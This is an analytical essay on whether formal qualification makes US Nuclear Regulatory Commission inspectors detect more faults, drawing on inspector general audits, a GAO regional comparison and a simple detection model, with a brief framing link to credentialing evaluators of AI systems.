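# Does formal qualification make nuclear inspectors catch more? The evidence, and what it implies for AI evaluators

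## How nuclear inspectors are qualified and what they report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's civilian nuclear facilities and sends inspectors to check that the companies running them, its licensees, follow the rules. New inspectors must complete a set training programme and usually pass an oral examination. The agency then qualifies them, which means it formally decides that they may inspect a given area independently. The requirement is meant to help inspectors catch more. Whether it does is an empirical question that also matters outside nuclear power, for instance to anyone deciding whether people who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities should hold credentials. Much of the public evidence concerns the NRC because independent auditors have reviewed its inspectors several times and published their findings.

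Licensees run their own safety checks, and the NRC also inspects the plants. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found things the licensees had missed, some of them significant. The staff member added that nobody catches everything.

### Who inspects

The NRC relies mainly on resident inspectors, inspectors from its regional offices, and inspectors from headquarters to inspect reactors. Each plant normally has two resident inspectors, who work there permanently and live nearby. They know reactor operations, routinely walk through the plant, and keep the regional office informed of the plant's condition.

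According to the NRC's *Inspection* page, regional inspectors travel from offices in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Illinois and Texas. Many specialise in a field such as engineering, radiation protection or security. Among other things, visiting inspectors check whether a plant could withstand an earthquake and whether its valves and pumps would work in an emergency. Headquarters staff inspect the firms that design and build equipment such as fuel storage casks, and fill gaps in regional teams.

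The amount of inspection has recently fallen. On March 25, 2026 the commissioners voted to reduce the baseline programme, the routine inspection that every plant receives. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in baseline hours at 38%, including savings from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspection. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the revisions as the most substantial since the present system began in April 2000. Before the vote, officials told Nilsen that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) also reported a plan to join licensing and inspection teams, and by September the Senate Appropriations Committee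 (2026) was writing to the NRC's chairman about a completed reorganisation. Audits from 2025 and earlier therefore describe an agency with a different structure and more inspection hours.

### Training, examination and upkeep

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) describes qualification in three steps: initial training, then a qualifying activity that is usually an oral board, then further training to maintain the qualification. The details vary between programmes. Those for reactor inspectors are in the NRC inspection manual chapter *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025).

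A trainee reactor inspector has 24 months to qualify. Training combines self-study, classroom courses and supervised work at plants, and the trainee keeps a "qualification journal" in which a supervisor or an experienced colleague signs off each item. Some courses end in a written exam, usually with a pass mark of 70%, and trainees who fail can study the material again and retake the exam. Before full qualification, the supervisor can grant a basic certification that allows the trainee to carry out limited parts of an inspection under detailed supervision.

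The oral board has at least three members, who may range from a fellow inspector to a division director. The chair must be a branch chief or more senior manager, and cannot be the candidate's immediate supervisor. A session takes about two hours. The NRC tells boards to ask few technical questions and to avoid testing factual recall at length. Instead, members describe situations from the field and judge how well the candidate applies knowledge to an inspector's work. They can recommend qualification, order remedial work followed by a second board, or recommend against any further attempt. The regional administrator or a director makes the final certification.

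The board, in other words, is a structured conversation. Nobody on it hides a fault in a piece of equipment and waits to see whether the candidate finds it. Engineers call a test of that kind a performance demonstration, and an oral board is a different thing, even if good answers about a scenario probably say something about how a person would behave in a plant. (Resident inspectors in training now have a route of their own, with mentors who assess them task by task and a practical assessment in a simulated setting at the end.)

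Reactor inspectors must take refresher training every three years after they qualify, but the inspector general's auditors found that the agency tracked this training informally. Inspectors whose qualification lapses must meet the refresher conditions before they inspect alone again.

### Interim qualification and credit for experience

Full qualification lets a person carry out all inspections in their classification independently, with only routine supervision. The programme for nuclear materials and spent fuel also has an interim qualification, which, unlike basic certification, allows some independent work. In its *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Region II's Inspections* (2023), the NRC Office of the Inspector General quotes the agency's definition, under which staff may work independently in specified areas once they have completed the training for those areas,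 even if they have not yet met every requirement in the journal.

Experience can replace parts of the training. The reactor manual encourages supervisors to accept earlier work and training, whenever possible, as evidence that a candidate already has the required knowledge or skill. The branch chief decides and must put the justification in the candidate's training record. A division director can ask for an equivalency examination if there is doubt.

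Inspectors who receive this sort of credit have a shorter path to the oral board, but they still have to face it. For licence reviewers and project managers, who do not inspect, a branch chief can review what a person knows and recommend qualification with no further activity, a practice the NRC calls grandfathering. The NRC's *Training Requirements and Qualification Journal for Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation Inspector* also allows grandfathering for inspectors of spent fuel storage, and it lets a division director waive the oral board for someone who already holds another qualification.

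Qualified inspectors can therefore have met rather different requirements. A former plant engineer with credit for much of the journal can receive the same certificate as a recent graduate who completed every item. This complicates any comparison between qualified and unqualified inspectors, because an unqualified inspector may have years of relevant experience but no certificate, or may have neither.

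### Why a reactor inspector needs a second qualification for spent fuel

Each qualification covers a specific area. The reactor programme alone has 17 classifications, including fire protection, cybersecurity and emergency preparedness, and a separate programme covers the safety of spent fuel storage.

When nuclear fuel loses its efficiency, plants move it from the reactor to a pool, where it sits under at least 20 feet of water. These pools are approaching capacity and the United States has no permanent disposal site, so plants move fuel into sealed casks on a pad outside the reactor building. The NRC calls this storage site an independent spent fuel storage installation, or ISFSI. To load a cask, workers lift fuel out of the pool, place it in a canister, weld or seal the lid, put the canister in a protective outer shell and move it to the pad. An inspector watching this work has to judge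 the cranes, welds, radiation protection and choice of fuel assemblies.

Reactors and storage also fall under different parts of the federal nuclear regulations, Part 50 and Part 72 respectively. A storage inspector needs to understand how the plant's licence relates to the NRC's certificate for the cask design, and which changes a licensee may make without asking the agency first. Several NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that a person qualified for reactors is not necessarily ready to inspect storage. Some added that the inspection has to be right from the start because fuel may stay on the pad for 20 to 60 years and must then be retrievable.

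The size of the gap in knowledge is debatable. The NRC treats reactor inspectors as having equivalent training for much of the storage qualification journal, and it offers operations, engineering and radiation protection inspectors a shorter "cross-qualification", which can be partial or full. The partial version requires selected courses and study, plus a storage inspection alongside a qualified inspector, and it allows inspectors to inspect storage operations, including cask loading, alone. The full version adds subjects such as pad construction and testing before first use, and it covers every storage inspection procedure. The NRC's *Inspection Program for Storage of Spent Reactor Fuel* (2026) allows only qualified inspectors to carry out safety inspections of these sites. An earlier version had the same rule, but one of the four regions did not follow it between 2012 and 2020.

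The rules on working across classifications are less strict within the reactor programme. Inspectors who move permanently to another classification have two years to meet its requirements and do not sit a second board. Supervisors may also assign an inspector work outside their classification after checking that the inspector has the knowledge for it.

### What an inspection produces

Inspectors work from written procedures that set out objectives, requirements and an estimate of the hours needed. They watch work in progress, read records, interview staff and compare what they see with the licence and the regulations. When something falls short, they have to decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, they document it as a finding, and the NRC grades the finding by its significance for safety:

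| Grade | Safety significance |
|---|---|
| Green | Very low |
| White | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Substantial |
| Red | High |

The colour reflects how much the shortcoming matters for safety, not how hard it was to spot, so a subtle error in a calculation may be rated Green.

A violation is a breach of a legal requirement, and many findings have an associated violation. At a plant in the southeast, for example, inspectors issued a Green finding and a violation because the licensee's site procedures omitted the maximum lifting height for a cask. The NRC grades some violations on another scale, from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. It calls this route traditional enforcement and uses it for activities specific to spent fuel storage. If a storage inspection at a reactor site finds a problem with reactor equipment or programmes, the NRC uses the colour system instead. One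 licensee received a Level IV violation because its tests did not include the design flow rates for the units that cool a cask during transfer.

Licensees have to correct minor violations, but under the NRC's enforcement policy these violations generally don't require enforcement action or an entry in the inspection report. A researcher who counts findings in published reports will therefore undercount what inspectors noticed, possibly by a lot.

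The NRC has also changed how it separates minor issues from more-than-minor ones. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved new screening criteria along with the cut in inspection. NRC staff had warned them that the thresholds for Green security findings would need to be reconsidered if they did so. A drop in findings after March 2026 could come from safer plants, fewer inspection hours or a higher threshold for documenting issues.

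The earlier trend in findings is ambiguous too. One NRC commissioner, who voted for the cuts, took the long decline in findings above Green as a sign that plants had improved, but findings would also decline if inspectors had become worse at detecting problems. Unplanned reactor shutdowns and events that might have led to accidents had also declined, which supports the commissioner's view because they depend much less on what inspectors notice.

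### Who checks the inspectors

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) belongs to the agency but works independently of its management. The OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) describes the office's mission as independent audit and investigative oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, works for Congress and reviews agencies across the federal government. The OIG measures the NRC's management against the internal control standards that the GAO publishes.

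In its 2025 audit of qualification programmes, the OIG examined whether the NRC managed and tracked qualifications adequately. Auditors surveyed 1,973 employees, of whom 519 replied, and looked for the qualification records of 148 people whose posts required them. The OIG made three recommendations and gave management 30 days to report what it had done or planned to do about each.

An investigation starts from an allegation or a concern and is meant to establish what happened. The 2023 special inquiry began when a member of an NRC working group complained that one region was using inspectors without the right qualification. Investigators interviewed more than 20 witnesses, read inspection reports and internal assessments, and sent their findings to the NRC's chair for whatever action he thought appropriate.

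An audit can show how well a system works across an agency, within the limits of its sample. An investigation can reconstruct one case in detail, but the case may be far from typical because somebody already suspected trouble there. The OIG based both of these reports on documents and on what people told it, and neither included a new search of the plants for faults that inspectors had missed.

### Qualification, competence and inspection quality

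A qualification records that a person met certain requirements, or that a manager accepted a substitute for those requirements. Competence here means the ability to find faults. The NRC defines "competency" more broadly, as the knowledge, skills and attitudes that an inspector needs to perform successfully. Inspection quality is the share of the faults present that inspectors find.

An experienced engineer may be competent without a certificate, and a qualified inspector may have lost the skill since passing the board or never have had much of it. Even a competent inspector can do a poor inspection if there are too few hours, the procedure covers the wrong equipment, or a manager decides not to pursue a concern. If an inspection misses a problem, the inspector's qualification is therefore one of several possible causes.

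The direct measure of inspection quality is the detection rate, the share of the faults present that an inspector finds. If two inspectors each report six faults, but one plant has eight and the other has thirty, their detection rates are 75% and 20%. At a working plant, nobody knows the total number of faults. The NRC's monitoring of its training does not supply that number either. At least once a year, programme offices review board results, feedback forms and comments from the regions. These can show how candidates fare and what staff think of the programme, but not how many faults qualified inspectors missed.

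## Four views of what qualification does

There is no count of missed faults, so people who know inspection well have been able to disagree about qualification for years. They hold roughly four positions, which some have argued for openly and others have mostly just acted on.

### Inspectors need training in the specific area

To recognise a fault, an inspector has to know what the correct state looks like. Someone who knows nothing about spent fuel storage can watch a crane lift a cask and see nothing wrong. A trained inspector knows that the cask's design sets a maximum lifting height, and checks whether the site procedures include it. General inspection skill does not supply facts like this, and extra time may not help an inspector who doesn't know to compare the procedures with the design documents.

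The NRC applies this reasoning even within reactor inspection. An operations inspector who moves to another site must take training specific to that site's reactor vendor within two years. The agency added this deadline for new reactor types in 2005, after a recommendation from its inspector general.

The NRC's Executive Director for Operations, who oversees the agency's staff, gave the clearest statement of the view. In the 2023 special inquiry by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the director called inspector qualifications "fundamental" and said that sending inspectors into the field without them "does not meet my expectations". The director said that proper qualifications help the NRC produce good work and maintain outside confidence in the agency, and that companies with plants in several regions expect consistent treatment. Only the point about good work concerns what inspectors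 find, because qualifications could maintain confidence and consistency without helping inspectors find more faults.

Some inspectors who worked without the spent fuel qualification also support this view. One told the investigators that the written procedure was too "high level" to guide an inspector without additional training, and another described "a steep learning curve". Their testimony is useful evidence of how prepared they felt, but not of how much they missed, because people cannot report faults they didn't notice.

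### Related training and experience are enough

From 2012 to 2020, the NRC's southeastern office, Region II, used resident inspectors with reactor qualifications to inspect repeat loadings of spent fuel. The region's senior officials told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that they knew the practice did not align with policy but believed it met the policy's intent. The inquiry records little of their reasoning, though it isn't hard to make a good case for their view.

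Qualification is meant to ensure that inspectors have enough knowledge and skill. A resident inspector has already completed a long training programme, knows the plant's equipment and staff, and is on site during loading. A visiting specialist knows the cask rules better but the plant less well. If most faults involve things that reactors and storage share, such as cranes, radiation protection and record-keeping, the resident could plausibly catch at least as many faults as the specialist. The remaining gap might close quickly with practice, since two residents felt proficient after a few storage inspections.

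The NRC accepts much of this argument in its rules, including those on credit for experience and grandfathering. Under its reactor manual, inspectors qualified in operations or engineering may be able to inspect fire protection or cybersecurity without the specialised training, unless the relevant procedure requires it. In March 2026 the commissioners went further and gave resident inspectors some areas that regional specialists had covered, with new training "as needed". One commissioner praised the staff for giving more flexibility to the inspectors who best understand the strengths and weaknesses of their sites.

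Both sides accept that experience can replace some training, and they differ mainly on who has to check that it does. The Executive Director agreed that a policy needs a process for exceptions, but wanted those exceptions to have "guardrails", including documented approval from headquarters. Region II had not obtained that approval.

### Time, scope and willingness to act matter more

Qualification makes no difference to equipment that no inspector looks at. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, makes this case by pointing to how little inspectors see. According to the group, the NRC once asked its senior managers what percentage of a plant's activities, including tests, maintenance and changes in reactor power, NRC inspectors witness or evaluate each year, and the answer was 5%. The group compared this to inspecting with a strobe light instead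 of a spotlight.

It then scaled up the results for 2011. Inspectors had issued 846 Green findings, so the group suggested they might have found another 16,074 if they had examined everything, but that estimate deserves little weight.

The calculation assumes that faults are as common in the unexamined 95% as in the sample, but inspectors deliberately choose the more important equipment. The group notes that they watch far more work on emergency generators than on light bulbs. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognised every fault in the sample. If they missed some, the estimate is too low.

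The group also argues, independently of the arithmetic, that when an NRC inspector finds a fault, the plant owner should repair the safeguards that missed it as well as the fault itself. Owners must already use qualified workers, written procedures, supervisors' reviews, tests and internal audits, so a fault that reaches an inspector has got past all of these, including the qualified workers. Repairing the safeguards would also prevent problems that no inspector ever sees.

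Lack of time also limits inspectors. One told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he didn't have time to inspect a fuel loading properly because he was the only resident inspector at the plant and also had reactor duties. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC guided inspectors in 2025 towards the minimum number of samples in each procedure, whereas they had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. An NRC staff member told Nilsen that the further cuts then under discussion could cause inspectors to miss things, but probably wouldn't lead to another major accident.

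NRC managers have a reasonable reply. Jeremy Groom, acting director of the reactor regulation office, said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness produce few findings because licensees now run those programmes well. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) similarly describes areas that take a lot of inspection effort and yield very few findings or safety benefits. If few faults are present, inspectors won't catch many more by looking at more equipment.

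An inspector can also find a problem that the regulator then fails to pursue. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told Nilsen that political influence over a regulator puts a whole country at risk, and cited the Fukushima accident in Japan. By Nilsen's account, independent inspectors had found safety problems at the plant, but government regulators effectively let it police itself. Macfarlane and the Union of Concerned Scientists are concerned about limits that training would leave in place, though neither argues that training is useless.

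### Only demonstrated detection counts

Technicians use ultrasound to look for cracks in the welds of reactor vessels and pipes. They are not NRC inspectors, but the nuclear industry has had to think hard about how to test them. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, published by the NRC in 2013, explains why the industry came to require performance demonstrations.

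Before that, a technician's employer issued the certificate. Candidates received training and took written and practical tests, but the guidelines left the standards to each employer and did not require periodic training. The engineering code also set detailed rules for calibrating equipment, scanning welds and reporting signals. Technicians still missed large, leaking cracks, and trials with known defects showed that inspections were less reliable than experts had believed.

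Researchers concluded that a written procedure could not make inspections reliable. A weld's shape or the structure of the metal can produce an echo like a crack's, and the procedures could not describe precisely how to tell them apart. A written examination is unlikely to be a good test of a skill that is so hard to describe. The obvious alternative is to give technicians cracked and uncracked samples and count their correct answers.

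The NRC engineers use two measures. The probability of detection is the chance that a technician finds a crack and correctly interprets it as one. The false call probability is the chance that the technician reports a crack in sound metal. Both measures are necessary because a technician who reported a crack in every weld would have a perfect probability of detection.

Short tests sometimes give the wrong result, however. Suppose a test has ten cracked samples and a candidate must find eight to pass. Someone who finds 80% of cracks in the long run will fail about one time in three, while someone who finds only 50% will pass about one time in eighteen. Longer tests are wrong less often but need many expensive samples.

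The industry settled for a shorter screening test, assuming that candidates would already have suitable training and extensive practical experience. The engineers stress that the test does not replace either. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has separately studied how much nuclear experience technicians need for reliable ultrasonic testing. The engineers would agree that a certificate without a demonstration isn't enough, but they don't go so far as to claim that only demonstrated detection counts.

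The NRC's newer programme for resident inspectors comes somewhat closer to measuring detection. Before a trainee starts working more independently, a manager or another assessor watches them on site and judges, among other things, whether they can identify issues that require follow-up. But the assessor doesn't know how many issues the site contains, so the assessment doesn't give a detection rate.

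### A simple model

The disagreement is easier to see if we break inspection into steps:

*Problems caught = problems present × share examined × chance of recognising a fault examined × chance of pursuing it*

Here is an example with invented numbers. A plant has 100 problems, and inspectors examine the places where 20% of them are. They recognise half of the problems in those places and pursue 90% of those they recognise, so they catch 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 problems.

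Suppose inspectors examine a fifth of 90 problems and recognize half of those they examine, so they catch 9. If better training raises the chance of recognition from 50% to 70%, they catch 12.6. If they instead examine all 90 at the original recognition rate, they catch 45. Even perfect recognition would bring the total to only 18 if they still examined a fifth of the problems.

This comparison overstates the practical advantage of widening scope, since examining everything would mean a fivefold increase that no regulator could afford. The factors multiply, so the same proportional increase in any of them has the same effect. Raising the share examined from 20% to 28% would also give 12.6. The choice therefore depends on which improvement costs less, which varies with the starting point. A team that already recognises 90% of faults, for example, has little to gain from training.

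In the model, if the share examined fell by 38%, in line with the NRC's cut in baseline hours, training would have to raise recognition from 50% to about 81% to keep the total at 9. The real loss should be smaller if the NRC has cut the least productive hours, as it intends.

In practice the factors affect one another. A trained inspector may choose better places to look, and may be more confident about pursuing a concern. An inspector with more time may recognise more. The model also ignores false alarms and treats a trivial fault as equal to a dangerous one. It is still useful for separating the four views:

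| View | What qualification changes | Evidence that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Specific training is necessary | Recognition | Inspectors with and without the qualification find the same share of known faults in the same time |
| Related experience is enough | Recognition, but experience raises it about as much | Experienced inspectors without the qualification miss faults that specialists find under the same conditions |
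| Other limits matter more | Recognition at most, with a small effect on the total | Inspectors often examine faulty equipment, with enough time and freedom to act, and fail to recognise the fault |
| Only demonstrated detection counts | Nothing reliably, unless candidates must find real or planted faults | Ordinary certificates predict detection as well as demonstrations do, or people who pass demonstrations do no better at work |

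People can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone might think that specific training greatly improves recognition, but that the NRC examines far too little for the improvement to matter much.

### The cruxes

A lot depends on whether anyone can measure inspection quality. In 2026 the NRC commissioners told staff to consider a formal process for assessing whether inspector training works, including feedback from inspectors and comparisons with other regulators. Like the agency's existing annual reviews, this process would not count missed faults, so evidence about those has to come from tests with known faults or from problems that surface later.

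If measurement is possible, a fair test of whether unqualified inspectors miss more would match them with qualified inspectors for experience and give both groups similar faults, hours and procedures. Without these controls, a difference in findings could come from any factor in the model.

The reason qualified inspectors miss a fault also matters. If they never examined the faulty equipment, more training in recognizing faults would not have helped. If they examined it and saw nothing wrong, better training might have. If they raised a concern that a manager dropped, the failure came after detection. Investigators can sometimes determine which of these happened in a particular case.

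The remaining disagreement is over whether certificates predict detection, and the answer may differ between an oral board, a written examination and a test with hidden defects. Even a certificate that predicts recognition very well may be a poor guide to the total caught, because test candidates have to examine every sample, while inspectors at a plant examine only some of what is there. In the example above, inspectors who recognised 90% of the faults they examined would still catch only about 16 of the plant's 100 problems.

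## What official reviews measure, and what they leave out

The NRC keeps records of which inspectors have qualified and of what inspectors find. If researchers could match the two, they could check whether inspectors with a particular qualification report more findings. That would be useful, though it wouldn't give a detection rate. The main official reviews haven't made this comparison. The inspector general's auditors have examined qualification records several times without comparing what the inspectors found. The GAO compared findings by region but didn't separate qualified inspectors from unqualified ones.

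### The search for 148 records

For its September 2025 audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General looked for the qualification records of 148 people whose posts required them. The auditors found records for 85 people (57%) in the agency's central training and document systems, and asked division directors about the other 63. The directors supplied records for 15 and said 41 were still in training. They could not produce records for the remaining seven.

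The 57% figure probably overstates the problem, because people still in training don't have qualification records yet. Excluding trainees, the central systems held records for 85 of 107 people (79%), and records existed somewhere for 100 (93%). The other seven all had several years of technical experience, but the auditors declined to say whether they were qualified. The trainees would be a bigger concern if some were already doing work that required the qualification, but the auditors did not report what work they were doing.

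We can also learn little about inspectors from this sample. The auditors drew it from three headquarters divisions in the reactor regulation office and from security risk analysts in the four regions. The headquarters staff needed a qualification designed for licence reviewers, project managers and other technical specialists. The sample included no resident inspectors. The auditors chose these groups based on their own judgement of risk and some patterns in survey comments, so we can't generalise the percentages to the whole agency.

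The audit's survey had a wider reach. The auditors sent it to about two-thirds of the NRC's staff, and 26% of the recipients replied. Of the 519 respondents, 389 held at least one qualification. Participation was voluntary and anonymous, and people with a complaint about the system may have been more likely to respond. When the auditors asked how staff were reminded to refresh their qualifications, 67% of respondents said they kept track themselves. Only 11% received automatic emails, and 25% received no reminder at all. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

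An inspector who tracks her own training in a calendar may be just as up to date as one who gets an email reminder. Two other survey questions covered whether respondents knew of colleagues working without the proper training or qualification, and whether they knew of any whose qualifications had not been refreshed. Those answers would have been more informative, but the auditors published no tally for either question.

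The audit did find one way an unqualified person could end up on an inspection. Regions that are short of staff sometimes borrow people from headquarters, and regional officials check their qualifications by email, phone or word of mouth. The officials have no central database to search. Many companies the NRC regulates do have such a database, with colour-coded warnings and automatic reminders, because they worry about what could happen if a worker's training lapsed.

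Poor records also make the link between qualification and results harder to study. In November 2024 an NRC commissioner asked how many qualified licensing and environmental reviewers the agency employed, and the personnel office had to assemble the answer from smaller lists held across the agency. Finding out which qualifications each inspector held on the day of a particular inspection would be much harder. The NRC is now centralising its records, which could eventually make such a study practical.

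### How the audits get from training to inspection

For each problem in the inspector general's recent audit reports, the auditors describe what the rules require, what they found, why the problem occurred and why it matters. One would expect evidence about inspections in the last of these. In the 2025 audit, the auditors wrote that staff who had not completed refresher training "might miss pertinent information" related to their position. They gave no example of an inspector missing a fault for this reason.

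The NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Safety Inspections* (2024) has the same gap. It covers small research reactors, most of them at universities. The auditors examined five inspectors' qualification documents and could not verify that any of the five had completed three of the six requirements for keeping their knowledge up to date. The inspectors told the auditors that they attended exchange forums, carried out joint inspections and read new licence amendments and incident reports, but the agency had not kept the documents to prove it.

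The auditors also found problems with credit for earlier experience. One inspector had not used the required form, a division director had failed to sign two other forms, and the agency had exempted one inspector from the qualification process without any record that it had evaluated that person's experience. The auditors warned that without better controls, inspectors "may lack" up-to-date skills or the knowledge to perform inspections. They did not test whether any of the five lacked those skills or that knowledge.

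Some NRC managers disagreed that the missing documents mattered. They told the auditors that inspectors stay proficient through on-the-job work and joint inspections, so tracking refresher training was unnecessary. This is a version of the view that experience is enough, but the audit had too little data to test it. Over three years, the auditors counted 63 inspections and 21 findings at these reactors. Even if the five inspectors had made all of those findings, each would have averaged about four, which is far too few to compare one inspector with another. NRC staff had also entered only 10 of the 21 findings in the agency's central inspection database.

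In March 2021 the inspector general had looked at inspectors who check that licensees can account for nuclear material, such as enriched uranium. According to a later summary by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the existing inspectors were qualified, but there were worryingly few of them. A new inspector could need more than two years to qualify, and the NRC had no plan for qualifying people faster if it had to. The concern about capacity is sound, because an agency with too few inspectors will examine less, however good they are. Since the long qualification process was part of the problem, a stricter requirement could reduce the number of faults caught even if it made each inspector more skilled.

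The latest of these audits, published in June, is the NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Cybersecurity inspectors check whether plants protect their digital systems from attack. To stay qualified, they must take part in at least one cybersecurity inspection every three years and attend an annual meeting. Inspectors told the auditors that they wanted more targeted training and that the qualification programme did not describe how inspections are now done. The NRC had a contract that included quarterly training sessions but had never asked the contractor to develop them.

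The auditors concluded that undefined training requirements "could lead to knowledge gaps" and make future inspections less effective, but they still called the programme robust. They defined a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, efficient and effective inspection processes, and sufficient resources. That definition is sensible for an audit, but it already includes qualification, so the favourable verdict can't count as evidence that qualification makes inspections better.

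A comparison would probably be easiest to attempt in cybersecurity. The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors, who average about three years of experience, and eight have less than one year. Inspectors identified 339 performance deficiencies from January 2022 to September 2025, and the agency collects the findings in one dashboard. An analyst could check whether teams with more experienced members found more deficiencies.

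The answer would still be hard to interpret. Each team in those years had two qualified inspectors and two contractors, so there were no unqualified teams for comparison. Findings have declined since 2022, so newer inspectors would look worse than those who started earlier even if they were equally good. Several people also shape each finding. After each inspection, staff from headquarters and the other regions discuss the results, and the region may then change a finding's severity or withdraw it. Some licensees complained that many findings came from unclear guidance and inspectors' interpretations of it. If they are right, some of the 339 deficiencies reflect a disagreement about the rules more than a weakness in a plant's security.

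The auditors compared the NRC with its own rules and with federal standards for internal control, under which an agency should make sure its staff are competent. An agency should know whether its inspectors have done their mandatory training, and it should not wait for an accident before fixing the records. Given that task, it would be unfair to blame the auditors for not testing whether training helps inspectors catch more faults, but their audits don't estimate how many more faults inspectors would catch with better training. The 2023 inquiry into spent fuel did find inspectors working without the required qualification, but it too started from a breach of policy.

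### Findings by region

The GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) came closer to measuring results. It compared the NRC's four regions, using NRC data on all 65 plant sites from 2000 to 2012. It separated lower-level findings (Green findings and Severity Level IV violations) from serious ones (everything above those grades). Only about 2% of the roughly 12,000 findings were serious.

| | Region I (Northeast) | Region II (Southeast) | Region III (Midwest) | Region IV (West) |
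|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Lower-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Lower-level findings per 1,000 hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Reactors at plants in a company fleet | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

Over 13 years, inspectors in Region IV recorded 2.7 times as many lower-level findings per reactor as inspectors in Region II. The number of findings is large enough that chance is not a plausible explanation. All four regions used the same national qualification programme for reactor inspectors, so the gap was not caused by one region having a qualification requirement that another lacked. The data can't show how closely each region followed the requirement.

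NRC officials offered several explanations, and the GAO checked the ones it had data on. One was that more inspection hours lead to more findings. Region IV spent more hours per reactor than Region II, but not nearly enough to explain the gap in findings. Region I spent the most hours per reactor and had the second-lowest number of findings.

The GAO reported that, after allowing for inspection hours and reactors, Region IV had more than 3.5 times as many findings as Region II. This exaggerates the difference because it corrects for size twice. A region with more reactors also has more inspection hours, so findings per hour already allow for its size. Dividing by the number of reactors as well makes a large region look less productive merely because it is large. Without that second division, Region IV had 2.3 times as many findings per hour as Region II. Hours therefore explain only a little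 of the original difference.

The officials also suggested that reactors under increased oversight attract more scrutiny. But Region II had more of these reactors than Region IV in 36 of the 48 quarters that the GAO examined. Age doesn't explain the difference either, because older reactors are expected to have more findings, and Region IV's reactors were about five years younger on average than Region II's.

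Ownership fits the regional differences in findings better. When a company runs several plants, it often responds to a finding at one by making improvements at all of them. Almost all of Region II's reactors belonged to such fleets, compared with fewer than a quarter of Region IV's. However, Region III had a larger share of its reactors in fleets than Region I, yet more findings per reactor. With only four regions, it's easy to find a factor that matches the ones with the most and fewest findings. The GAO said only that ownership might be a factor, and it could not analyse the quality of maintenance because the data weren't readily available.

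NRC officials, including some resident inspectors in Region IV, told the GAO that Region IV identified lower-level findings more aggressively than the other regions. Some branch chiefs drew the line between minor and more-than-minor problems differently. Regions could also combine several issues into one finding or report them separately, so two inspectors who noticed the same faults could produce different counts. Some of the officials thought this discretion was good. Plant managers were less happy because they had to spend limited resources on more issues with very low risk.

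### Why inspectors with the same qualification report different numbers

A national qualification programme sets the same courses and requirements for everyone, but trainees do much of their learning alongside local supervisors and colleagues, from whom they presumably learn what is worth writing up. If a region has unusually strict habits, the qualification process may well pass them on. An internal NRC review in 2006 examined how regions identified the broader weaknesses behind findings. It concluded that each region was following the guidance but had its own culture and exercised some subjective judgement.

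Managers also matter, because an inspector's observation has to pass their review before it becomes a finding. According to NRC officials, serious findings are more consistent across regions because they get much more review, including from headquarters. The numbers broadly fit this. Region IV had only 13% more serious findings per reactor than Region II, a difference that could easily be chance. Region III was the exception, mainly because it had more than three times as many violations at Severity Level III as the other regions.

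If the plants in Region IV had been 2.7 times as faulty as those in Region II, one might expect a similar gap in serious findings. The absence of that gap is some evidence that the regions differed in how they treated small problems, but it doesn't show whether Region IV's inspectors were stricter or better at finding faults. Serious faults are sometimes obvious without an inspection, for instance when a pump fails, while small faults usually stay hidden until somebody looks closely. Unusually observant inspectors could therefore find many more small faults than other inspectors but about the same number of serious ones.

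These explanations are hard to separate because, in the model from the previous section, several modest differences can multiply into a large one. If plants in Region IV had about 40% more problems, inspectors there were about 40% more likely to recognise them, and stricter managers made recognised problems about 40% more likely to be pursued, the total caught would be 2.7 times as high.

The disputed findings are minor, but they may still matter. *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (NRC, 2015) gives the example of improper maintenance of minor electrical transformers. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nuclear engineer who once trained NRC staff, told CBS News that tolerating minor problems sets the stage for major ones. If he is right, a region that records few minor faults may be missing early warnings. Researchers studying inspectors also have to rely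 mostly on minor findings. Serious findings averaged about one per reactor every five years, so a comparison that used only those would take a very long time.

### What the NRC did about the gap

The NRC had tried to reduce regional differences before the GAO's review. Starting in 2009, it ran a pilot in which inspectors from different regions worked together on team inspections. Regional managers also visited one another's offices and discussed cases by video. Mixed teams are a promising way to compare inspectors because everyone sees the same plant. But the initiative produced no formal report, and officials told the GAO that the sample of activities was too small to support conclusions about the whole agency.

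The GAO recommended a comprehensive analysis of the causes. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2013) agreed to carry one out, though it maintained that its oversight process was reliable and effective. The letter, signed by Allison Macfarlane, listed inspector training among the things that make oversight objective and consistent, but gave no evidence of how much training contributes.

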